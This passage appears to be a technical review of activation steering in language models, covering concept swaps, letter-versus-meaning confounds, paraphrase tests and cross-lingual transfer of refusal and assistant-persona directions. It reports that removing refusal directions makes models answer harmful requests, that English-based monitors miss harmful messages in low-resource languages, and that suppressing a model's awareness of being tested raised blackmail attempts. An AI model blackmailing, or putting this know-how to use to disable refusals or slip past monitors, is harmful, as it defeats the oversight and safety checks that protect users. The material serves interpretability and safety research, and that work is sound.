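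In another test, the researchers applied the same swap to several questions. When they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital of France, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 word pairs per question. The answer that fit the new word ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

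A direction that only promoted one answer could not have produced a city, a language and a continent. Still, an ordinary exchange failed in three trials out of five, most often when the original word's direction was weak before the exchange. Exchanging countries worked best. Exchanging number words worked poorly, either because the model does small sums without these directions or because its representation of a number doesn't match the direction of the number's token.

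### Synonyms, translations and phrases

All these swaps replace one thing with a different thing, such as a spider with an ant, so they don't test whether the direction for "umbrella" also controls "brolly". Other results in the same work suggest that several directions share a meaning. After the model had read the single word "shark", the lens also ranked "whale", "fish" and "ocean" highly.

In one experiment the researchers tried to remove a whole idea, Sonnet 4.5's recognition that a test scenario was artificial. They removed 28 directions at once, including "fake", "fak" and "faker", "mock" with and without a capital letter, and "simulation", "simulate" and "simulator". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts, which the scenario made possible, rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so the directions had influenced the model's decisions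 as well as its wording.

The removal worked, but the researchers had to compile what was in effect a word list, with separate entries for inflections, capitals and fragments. An operator who wanted to suppress mentions of umbrellas this way would need a similar list. Because the experiment removed all 28 directions together, it also doesn't show how much removing the "fake" direction alone would have achieved.

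One example suggests that steering with English words can also change answers in other languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". After the researchers replaced the English directions "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". In another test, however, the Chinese character for "fake" ranked near the top alongside the English word, so an idea can be active under tokens from two languages at once. *J-Space* lists such translations among the method's weaknesses, along with words that have several meanings. For example, a direction for "umbrella" may not distinguish the object from an umbrella organisation.

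The basic method also covers only concepts that have a single token, so a name such as "David Mayer" has no direction of its own, and neither does a word that the tokenizer splits. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge this limit and describe an extension to longer words and phrases.

### What the exchange left unchanged

The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

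The model evidently used the language in two ways, and the exchange affected only one of them. An operator who suppressed the direction for "Italian" might therefore stop a chatbot from naming Italian or answering questions about it, but not from writing in it. The effect was similarly selective when the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at every position over many layers. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions about general knowledge hardly changed.

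Suppressing a direction could backfire when combined with an instruction. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated text, the concept's direction became somewhat active, but it stayed inactive without the instruction. In one task, a model needed a word's direction in the earlier layers to avoid mentioning the word, but not to say it. Saying it required the direction in later layers. So if an operator forbids mentioning umbrellas in the prompt and also removes the "umbrella" direction from the earlier layers, the removal may make it harder for the model to obey.

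### A direction that followed the letter C

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) derived steering directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms. The questions used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The prompt described the situation, listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:".

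The researchers paired situations that differed only in such a detail and averaged the differences in activations at the end of the prompt. This method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is a common way to compute a difference between averages. They added the resulting directions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about three quarters of the way through each network.

The examples for steering from "taboo" to "expected" always paired "expected" with the letter C and "taboo" with A. A direction for C would therefore look exactly like a direction for the meaning "expected" as long as the test used the same letters. To separate the two, the researchers froze each direction and reassigned the letters, a method they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation.

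They measured the effect on the log probabilities of the letters. If $\Delta_C$ is the amount by which steering changes the log probability of C, and $\Delta_A$ is the change for A, the effect under the original letters is

$$\Delta_C - \Delta_A$$

Steering raised the natural log-odds of the target letter against the other one by 4.63, averaged over the models and the three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length. This multiplied the odds by about 100.

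In one reassignment, A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal. A direction for the meaning should now raise A relative to B, while a direction for the letters should go on raising C relative to A:

$$\text{meaning} = \Delta_A - \Delta_B, \qquad \text{letter} = \Delta_C - \Delta_A$$

Suppose steering changes the log probabilities by −1 for A, −0.67 for B and +2 for C. The letter effect is then $2 - (-1) = 3.00$ and the meaning effect is $-1 - (-0.67) = -0.33$. The three changes are made up, but 3.00 and −0.33 are the averages that Gao and colleagues found for this reassignment. Steering still multiplied the odds of the old target letter by about 20, while it slightly lowered the odds of the intended meaning relative to its counterpart.

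The other reassignments gave these results:

| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

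The steering direction matched the letters more closely than the meaning in every case. It matched the meaning best when A still stood for taboo, where following the old letters sometimes leads to the right answer anyway.

In the earlier tests C was always on the third line, so the direction might have followed the line instead of the letter. In a larger test the researchers varied the order of the lines and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, which gave 108 combinations. In all four models, the position on the page mattered less than the label's place in its series. Qwen2.5 7B, however, followed the meaning more than the label, with an effect of 2.20 for meaning and 1.55 for the label.

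Changing the symbols also weakened the effect, which in Mistral 7B fell from 4.68 with A, B, C to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with digits. In Mistral, this direction apparently favoured mainly particular letters and, to a lesser extent, whichever symbol held the same position in another series.

### The small part that did most of the work

Gao and colleagues measured how the letters' scores respond to small changes in the activation to find which part of the steering direction was responsible. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, accounted for over 90% of this sensitivity. They then split the steering direction into a component made up of these directions and the remainder.

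The component had 15.4% of the direction's squared norm (the sum of the squares of its entries), so if the direction had length 10, the component would have length 3.9. Steering with the component alone kept 96.3% of the effect on the old letters, and steering with the remainder kept 1.0%. The researchers measured these effects as differences in probability, so they can't be compared with the 4.63. The remainder didn't contain a hidden direction for the meaning either, since its effect on the intended meaning was only about a third of the full direction's, which was already small.

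The Anthropic researchers found a similar concentration. They computed a representation of each unspoken step from ordinary prompts, without the lens, and isolated the part they could build by combining 25 of the lens's directions. This part typically made up 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the relevant word directions at their normal values.

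In both studies, a small component tied to the model's possible output produced most of the effect, but it behaved like a meaning in one and like a label in the other. The component's size and strength cannot show which it is, but changing what counted as the right answer did. Exchanging France for China led to a different word for each question, while the NormBank direction kept raising C even when C meant something else.

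The way the researchers built the directions probably explains much of the difference. They took the NormBank activations after the options, just before the answer letter. When they instead took them at the end of the situation, before the options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. But the effect on the meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007 on the probability scale, so this direction was no better for the meaning. The effects also depended on the layer. Halfway through the network, the meaning had a larger effect than the letters, but it had a smaller one in the later layers.

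### Other tasks, and answers in the model's own words

A related method, which steers selected attention heads, also favoured the old letters on NormBank in the three models where it worked. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, steering favoured the old letters on average under all five reassignments. Qwen again differed, with steering favouring the meaning under all five.

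In Social Chemistry 101, models judge actions as bad, ok or good. Averaged over the four models, steering moved the intended meaning in the right direction under every reassignment, and by more than it moved the old letters. The choice of layer could explain part of this reversal, because Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models near the middle of the network for this task, where the meaning had also done better on NormBank. The steering strength and the way of pairing examples differed as well, so the result does not establish that models represent good and bad more clearly than social expectations.

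For NormBank, the researchers computed a direction under each of the six assignments of letters to meanings and averaged them, so that no letter consistently accompanied a meaning. The averaged direction relied less on the letters in all four models, although in Mistral it still favoured them slightly. Averaging reduced the effect under the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised the effect when the models answered with the words themselves from 2.85 to 3.91, so a test that used only the original letters would have ranked the better direction last.

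Even so, neither direction made the models better at telling the chef from the engineer. Their accuracy in ranking such pairs fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the answer format. The researchers added the same vector to every prompt, so it pushed both situations towards "expected".

Multiple-choice scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the answer letters. The researchers tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two sizes of Llama 2. Three language models scored 918 freely written answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180.

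| Direction | Effect on multiple-choice score, 7B / 13B | Effect on written answers, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 / 3.81 | 0.29 / 2.72 |
| Refusal | 2.80 / 3.76 | −0.36 / 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 / −0.66 | 1.74 / 0.49 |

The two kinds of score have different scales and the steering strengths differed, so only the signs and the clear differences between rows mean much. The refusal direction strongly raised the score of the refusing option. Almost all of this effect remained when the researchers swapped the letters A and B, so the direction did not simply favor a letter. But the models refused no more often when they wrote their own answers. The sycophancy direction changed the written answers without raising the multiple-choice score. The averages also hide differences between models. The effect on written answers was statistically clear only in the 13B model for hallucination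 and only in the 7B model for sycophancy.

### Testing a direction on new wording

Computer programs are a convenient test of meaning, because two programs can look quite different and compute the same thing. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked models for short functions, such as one that adds up the digits of a number. After a model had read the request, they edited the activations it had stored for the end of the prompt. They then blocked its access to the request, so it had to write the program from the edited activations.

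The edits were again differences between averages. To change a Java request from the sum of the digits to their product, the researchers subtracted the average for "sum" in other programming languages from the average for "product" in those languages, then added the difference. An edit counted as a success only if the resulting program passed six tests. Edits from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits from the same language, which would be unlikely if the directions were tied to one language's vocabulary.

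However, the prompts that supplied the edits and the prompts that received them described each function in exactly the same words. This left rewording untested, so the researchers added paraphrase controls. In one, they computed the edit from three phrasings and applied it to a held-out fourth. In another, they computed the edit from a single fixed phrasing and applied it to a prompt that used a new one. Most edits still worked, but at a lower rate. The drop was larger for edits from the same programming language, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce it.

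In a stricter experiment, the researchers computed an edit for an added operation, such as squaring the result, and applied it to a prompt with a different function, programming language and wording. In 160 attempts per model, the edit produced the right program 111 times in RWKV-7, 88 times in Qwen3.6 27B, and 71 and 48 times in two Gemma 4 models. Random edits never did. Because all three changed at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of new wording, but they show that an edit can carry over to a new prompt and still fail often. In both Gemma models, it failed in more than half of the attempts.

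An edit can also change more than its builder intended. Christensen and colleagues used Haskell prompts to compute a direction for the difference between loops and recursion, where a function calls itself. When they applied it to a Java request, the model wrote valid Java in a style more typical of Haskell. Similarly, a direction for umbrellas computed only from British texts might shift the model toward British spelling.

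A failed edit tells an operator only about the location edited, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks a shared representation, either. Edits at the end of the prompt largely failed in Mistral Small 3.2, but the researchers suggest that this model may keep the relevant information somewhere else.

### Predicting which directions will work

Testing every direction in this way takes time, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth testing. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for such a sign in the activations from which an operator computes a direction. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

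$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering direction $\mathbf{u}$. Each term in the denominator adds up the variances of every coordinate in one set of activations, so it measures how widely that set scatters around its average. For the umbrella direction (2, 0), the numerator is 4. If each set has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the texts are more varied and each set has a total variance of 10, the ratio is 4/20 = 0.2, although the direction hasn't changed.

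The researchers compared this ratio with steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer grows as the steering gets stronger. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Within each model the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82. Across all models it stayed at 0.74 after they allowed for differences between datasets, and again after they allowed for differences between layers. A simpler measure, how closely the individual pairs of examples point in the same direction as their average, correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

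In artificial data with a known true direction, a high ratio mostly meant that the computed direction was close to the true one. This may explain the correlation, though Bhattarai and Alhanai say they have not shown a causal link. They also used only multiple-choice questions.

The ratio has a more basic limitation here, because it measures how cleanly two sets of examples separate but does not measure what separates them. If every example of "expected" ends just before a C and every example of "taboo" ends just before an A, the letters alone could produce a high ratio. An operator can use the ratio to discard directions that are unlikely to have an effect, but a direction that passes may still represent a letter rather than a meaning.

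### What a tester has to vary

For a question with two options, exchanging the letters is enough for a rough separation of meaning and label. If the two influences simply add up, the effect under the original letters is $e_1 = m + l$, where $m$ comes from the meaning and $l$ from the letter. After the exchange, the letter pulls the other way and the effect on the intended meaning is $e_2 = m - l$. Therefore

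$$m = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}, \qquad l = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{2}$$

If an umbrella direction has an effect of 4 with the original letters and −2 after the letters are exchanged, the meaning accounts for 1 and the letter for 3, though a tester who took only the first measurement would have reported 4.

The refusal direction passed this check but failed to produce refusals, so the tester also needs to have the model answer questions in its own words. The questions should differ enough that no single answer fits them all. For example, the tester could ask what to carry in the rain, what a doorman holds over arriving guests, and which object has ribs and a canopy. The tester should also run the same tests with a random direction of the same length, since any large push can disturb an answer.

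To claim that a steering direction controls a concept, the tester must also change the wording. The texts used to derive the direction could contain "umbrella", while the test prompts use "brolly" or "ombrello" or only describe the object. If the effect disappears, the direction suppresses only a word, even though it acts inside the model. The test prompts should also mention umbrella organisations, because a direction that suppresses those is affecting the word even when it has a different meaning.

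The tester should repeat all this at more than one layer and report each model separately. On NormBank, averaging over the four models would have hidden that Qwen mostly followed the meaning. The result also depended on the layer, favouring the meaning halfway through the network and the letter at a later layer.

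## English steering directions applied to other languages

The umbrella company's operator may have built a steering direction from English texts, but some of the company's customers write in Thai. If the English direction worked in every language the model can read, it would save the operator a lot of work collecting example texts in each one.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an English steering direction for umbrellas works in other languages. Existing studies cover broader behaviour, mainly whether a model declines harmful requests and whether it acts like an assistant. Their results range from near-perfect transfer to almost none, partly because they measure different things.

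### Refusal directions in 14 languages

A refusal direction is a steering direction that makes a model more or less likely to decline a request. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. For each language, they computed the direction by subtracting the model's average activations on 128 harmless requests from its average activations on 128 harmful requests that it was inclined to refuse.

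They tested the models on another 572 harmful requests per language. A classifier judged the answers after translation back into English. Without any steering, the models answered these percentages of the requests:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

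When the researchers removed the English direction from the activations, refusals fell sharply in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, so the models apparently use one mechanism for refusal in all these languages.

Adding the direction is closer to what an operator would want. Adding the English direction at a single layer stopped Gemma from answering any harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba, the share of harmful requests it answered fell only to 28%.

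Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the angle between the directions, which they measure with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. If the English direction is (2, 0) and the Thai one is (3, 4), the dot product is 6 and the lengths are 2 and 5, so the cosine is 6/10 = 0.6. A push of length 1 along the English direction then moves an activation by 0.6 along the Thai one. The researchers found consistently high cosines between the refusal directions of different languages at the layer and token position from which they took them, and so call the directions approximately parallel.

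Parallel directions don't explain why the models refuse less often in Thai or Korean. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English. They used the Silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.24 for Thai and 0.22 for German. So a harmful Thai request shifts the activation in the right direction but often too little to cause a refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama refused far less often in Yoruba than in German, even though Yoruba had a higher score, 0.32.

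This affects monitoring more than steering. A monitor measures how far the text has moved the activation along a direction, while steering changes the activation directly. Steering with the operator's English umbrella direction might therefore suppress talk of umbrellas in Thai, even though a monitor using the same direction would miss many Thai messages about them.

### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

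Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba clearly has few resources for language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment with three more low-resource languages: Belarusian, which is close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but written in Cyrillic. She tested only one model, Qwen2.5 14B, which answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English.

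| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction worked almost completely in Belarusian and about halfway in the other two languages. Ivanova concludes that how far the direction transfers to a language depends on how well the model already refuses in it.

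She also tested directions computed from the new languages, by removing them and measuring the change. Raw figures are misleading here, because a model that already answers 92% of harmful requests can hardly answer many more. She therefore divided each change by the room left for it:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful requests answered. The Belarusian direction had a large effect in English, Belarusian and Tajik and a small one in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction had almost none in English, and in Bashkir itself the share fell from 0.879 to 0.722. This gives $\Delta = -0.157/0.121 = -1.30$, so the model refused more often after the removal of what was supposed to be its refusal direction.

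By Ivanova's figures, the Tajik direction produced about 30% of the possible change in refusal in English and 63% in Belarusian, but had no effect in Tajik. Her claim that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusal in any language she tested is therefore too strong for the Tajik direction.

The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be poor because the model rarely refuses in those languages, which leaves few refusals from which to compute a direction. If so, an operator who wants more refusals in Bashkir would do better to compute the direction from English examples than from Bashkir ones. The same may hold for a subject that the model handles well in English but poorly in another language.

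Adding the English direction more than halved the share of harmful Bashkir requests that the model answered, even though the cosine between the English and Bashkir directions, about −0.01 at the layer Ivanova used, suggested it would have no effect. The two directions were more alike at later layers, around 35 to 40 instead of 30, so comparing them at one layer can miss a similarity at others. Translation errors may also have lowered the cosine. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

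The same caution applies to the most pessimistic of these studies. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{other}}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}}$$

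If the English difference is (2, 0) and the Hausa one is (0.1, 1.5), the measure is 0.2/4, or 5%. Unlike cosine similarity, it also falls when the other language's difference is shorter. In the main comparison, the measure was below 10%, and often negative, for 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

Native speakers also rewrote the translated prompts to fit local culture. The average directions from the literal and localised versions were similar, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Switching from English to Hausa therefore changed the direction far more than rewording the prompts within Hausa did.

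Oppong and colleagues take their results as strong evidence against a shared representation of harm in these languages. But they did not steer the models, and the Bashkir result shows that a direction can have an effect where the similarity is close to zero. They also made their main comparison at one fixed layer, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the layer and position with the greatest effect. The study is better evidence about monitoring, since a monitor that relied on the English direction would get hardly any signal from a harmful request in Hausa.

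### More refusals from English examples alone

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, did steer the models, using a direction computed from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. He set a minimum for how far each activation must lie along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the minimum for the activation's component along $\mathbf{v}$. If $\alpha$ is 5 and that component is 2, the formula adds 3, but if the component is already 6, it adds nothing.

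Faruna tested harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers. In Llama 3.1 70B, steering raised the share of refusals by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four. The smaller models gained less or began to refuse harmless requests too:

| Model | Language | Gain in refusals of harmful requests (points) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
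| Mistral 7B | Igala | 75 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | Yoruba | 25 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Igala | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yoruba | 35 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hausa | 51 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | Igala | 81 | 100 |

Llama 3 8B refused every request in Igala, so its 81-point gain in refusals is worthless. Faruna then replaced the steering direction with the direction of a single SAE feature, which raised this model's refusals by 62 points in Igala, 53 in Hausa and 6 in Yoruba. The new direction changed the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts much less than the original did, but he did not count how many harmless requests the model refused.

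Some of the gains in the smaller models are not real refusals either. Faruna read 128 outputs and judged 92% of the 70B model's refusals in Yoruba to be genuine, and 84% in Igala. Most of the smaller models' apparent refusals were replies that showed uncertainty about the language. *AfriGuard* (2026) also warns that poor output in African languages can look like a refusal and inflate safety scores. An operator who counts how often a chatbot fails to talk about umbrellas in Igala could likewise mistake poor output for refusal.

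Faruna also proposes a rule for predicting when English steering will fail, based on the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in a language before steering. He expects little improvement if this baseline is below 15%, and almost none, or even fewer refusals, if it is above 60%. He reports the best results for baselines between 18% and 46%.

The paper's own figures do not fit the lower limit well. The limit fits the SAE feature in Yoruba, where the baseline refusal rate was 14% and the gain was 6 points. But Qwen started from 1% in Yoruba, 2% in Igala and 4% in Hausa, and gained 35 to 51 points. The 70B model gained 100 points in Yoruba and Igala, so it must have refused nothing beforehand.

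The evidence for the upper limit is Arabic in Llama 3 8B, where the baseline refusal rate was 90% and the SAE feature lowered it by 48 points. But refusals in Arabic also fell in Qwen, from 11% to 1%, so a high baseline can't be the only cause. Faruna accepts this and attributes the failure in Arabic to a mismatch between the Arabic and English activations. However, harmful prompts in Yoruba were even further from the English ones by his own measure of distance, and steering worked in Yoruba.

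The Arabic results need checking. One of Faruna's tables lists a gain of 21 points for Arabic in Llama 3 8B, but the baseline was 90%, so the largest possible gain was 10 points. He also writes elsewhere that Arabic got worse in every model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B answered 16% of harmful Arabic requests and so refused about 84%, compared with 11% in Faruna's tests. The two studies used different requests and may have counted refusals differently. Wang and colleagues also report that adding the refusal direction reduced harmful answers across their languages, including Arabic. Until someone resolves the conflict, Faruna's advice not to steer Arabic chatbots with an English direction is a sensible precaution.

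### The assistant direction in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied a broader behaviour than refusal, the difference between a model's usual helpful manner and the way it answers when playing a character. They put 50 questions to Qwen3 32B in each of 31 languages, first with no role and then in 30 roles such as journalist, shaman and prisoner. The assistant direction is the average activation without a role minus the average activation with one.

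The cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, so random variation can't explain most of the difference. The Swahili estimate was noisier, and two runs agreed at 0.886. If the errors in the two languages are independent, one can correct for them by dividing by the square root of the product of these two figures:

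$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

The corrected value is still low, but it is far from zero, which is what two unrelated directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The cosine similarity was much higher for languages with more text on the web. Yoo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.774 between the cosine and a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of websites. The average cosine was 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. Similarity to English vocabulary no longer predicted the cosine after they accounted for web share. How much the tokenizer split a language's text into short tokens remained a separate predictor, so the tokenizer may explain part of the difference.

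Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text, but its steering direction had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one and also differed from those of the other languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona may include a habit of following rules, since Qwen3 models decline some political questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. An operator who used web share to predict transfer would have been wrong about Chinese, at least in a Chinese company's model.

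The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and a language model judged whether each answer fully played its role, so part of the difference could come from translation or judging errors that are more common in languages with little text.

### Why English steering worked anyway

To test whether the different directions mattered in practice, Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, along with an instruction to play an unscrupulous character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of them. Steering towards the assistant at the highest strength reduced this to 22.9%.

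At low strength, steering with a language's own direction reduced harmful help by 1.8 percentage points more than steering with the English direction. At higher strength, the reductions were similar and the difference was not statistically significant. However, these figures are averages over nine languages, including Italian, Vietnamese and Swahili, so the English direction's disadvantage could be larger in Swahili. Nearly a quarter of the harmful requests still succeeded.

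A low cosine is compatible with this result because later layers may use only part of a direction. Suppose the English assistant direction is (1, 0) and the Swahili one is (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. Suppose also that in later layers only the first number affects whether the model helps, while the second reflects something incidental, such as an odd style in the translated roles. A push of length 10 changes the first number by 10 along the English direction but by only 6 along the Swahili one, so English steering works better in Swahili than Swahili's own direction.

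If the second number made the decision instead, the English push would have no effect, even though the cosine would be the same. The cosine measures how much two directions overlap but not whether the overlap affects the answer. In the NormBank experiment, the small component that produced nearly all of the steering effect had a cosine of about 0.39 with the whole direction, almost the same as the cosine between the Swahili and English directions.

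A stronger push can also make up for partial alignment. In the example where the second number is incidental, a push of length 16.7 along the Swahili direction changes the first number by 10, but it also changes the second by 13.3, which may make the answer worse.

Yoo and colleagues cite several other results that are consistent with this. For example, directions computed from English logic problems worked in other languages, and directions for an "evil" persona transferred better from languages with a lot of text to those with little than the reverse. This agrees with what Ivanova found for refusal.

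### A threshold set in English

Operators often prefer to steer only when something seems wrong, so that ordinary conversations stay as they are. Activation capping does this for the assistant direction by setting a minimum and raising any activation that falls below it, as Faruna's method does. The standard minimum is the 25th percentile of activations in a sample of English conversations.

Yoo and colleagues measured where the model's default state, its average activation when it answers without a role, lies along the English direction. The default state was above the cap's minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the cap would change it in every language tested except English. Languages with less web text were generally further below the minimum.

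Suppose the minimum is 10, and ordinary answers lie at 12 in English and 6 in Swahili. The cap leaves the English answers alone but adds 4 to the Swahili ones, although nothing is wrong with them. This may be harmless, because steering towards the assistant also reduced harmful answers. The researchers measured only the positions, not how the cap would change the answers.

The same mismatch can make an alarm miss cases. Suppose the alarm goes off when a message scores at least 10 on an English umbrella direction. If Swahili messages about umbrellas score only 6, the alarm misses all of them. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch them, but many English messages about rain might also set off the alarm. The operator could set a separate threshold for each language, but this requires sample texts in each one, which the English direction was supposed to make unnecessary.

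Steering strength also needs adjusting for each language. Qwen's activations had an average length of 123 in Greek and 184 in Chinese, so a push of fixed length is larger relative to the activations in Greek. Yoo and colleagues adjusted the strength for each language before comparing directions, so their result supports using an English direction in other languages but not keeping the strength used for English.

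### Features that belong to one language

An operator who suppresses an SAE feature has to know whether it stands for umbrellas in general or only for umbrellas in English text. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features tied to a single language. They ran texts in 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B and recorded how often each feature fired in each one. If $q_k$ is language $k$'s share of a feature's total firing rate, the entropy

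$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

shows how widely the feature's activity is spread. For a feature that fires only on Thai text, $H = 0$. For one that fires equally often in three languages and never in the others, $H = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

Of about two million features, 540 met the researchers' criteria for being specific to a single language, and these were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine languages were more common in the early and middle layers. This fits the view that a model first converts text into a form that depends little on the language and later converts it back. A control meant to work in several languages may therefore work best in the middle of the network.

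When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features of one language, the model got worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening those features could make the model write in that language. Exchanging the words "Spanish" and "French" inside Claude had not changed the language it wrote in, but Andrylie and colleagues changed many features across many layers at once.

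We can infer little about subjects such as umbrellas from the number 540, because the search covered only features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens in some language and in at least 98% of its sample texts. A feature that fires only when a German text mentions umbrellas is far too rare to qualify. The model could have thousands of such features, and each would leave a gap in a control built from English text.

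The languages used to train an SAE also affect how well it steers. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared SAEs trained on English text with SAEs trained on several languages, testing them on translation and summarisation between languages. The multilingual SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B better on every measure, and the improvement was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. An operator with customers in several countries should therefore check which languages an SAE was trained on before choosing features from it.

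### Training the shared pathways

If requests in some languages fail to activate a model's refusal mechanism, a developer can try to strengthen the connection between them by further training. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) located the neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked such neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons were active together on harmful requests or if changing one affected the next. They call the linked neurons safety pathways.

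Some of these pathways were the same in English and in another language. To measure how much the shared ones mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of these pathways with its average on harmless requests. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the share of unsafe replies on one test from 33% to 92%. The same change to an equal number of random pathways made no difference.

For the repair, they trained the model on harmful requests with safe answers, in English and in translation, and updated only the parameters on the English safety pathways. These made up between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe replies fell as follows:

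| Test | Language | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x | Bengali | 40.1 | 2.1 |
| AdvBench-x | Swahili | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| MultiJail | Bengali | 49.5 | 10.8 |
| MultiJail | Swahili | 37.8 | 5.7 |

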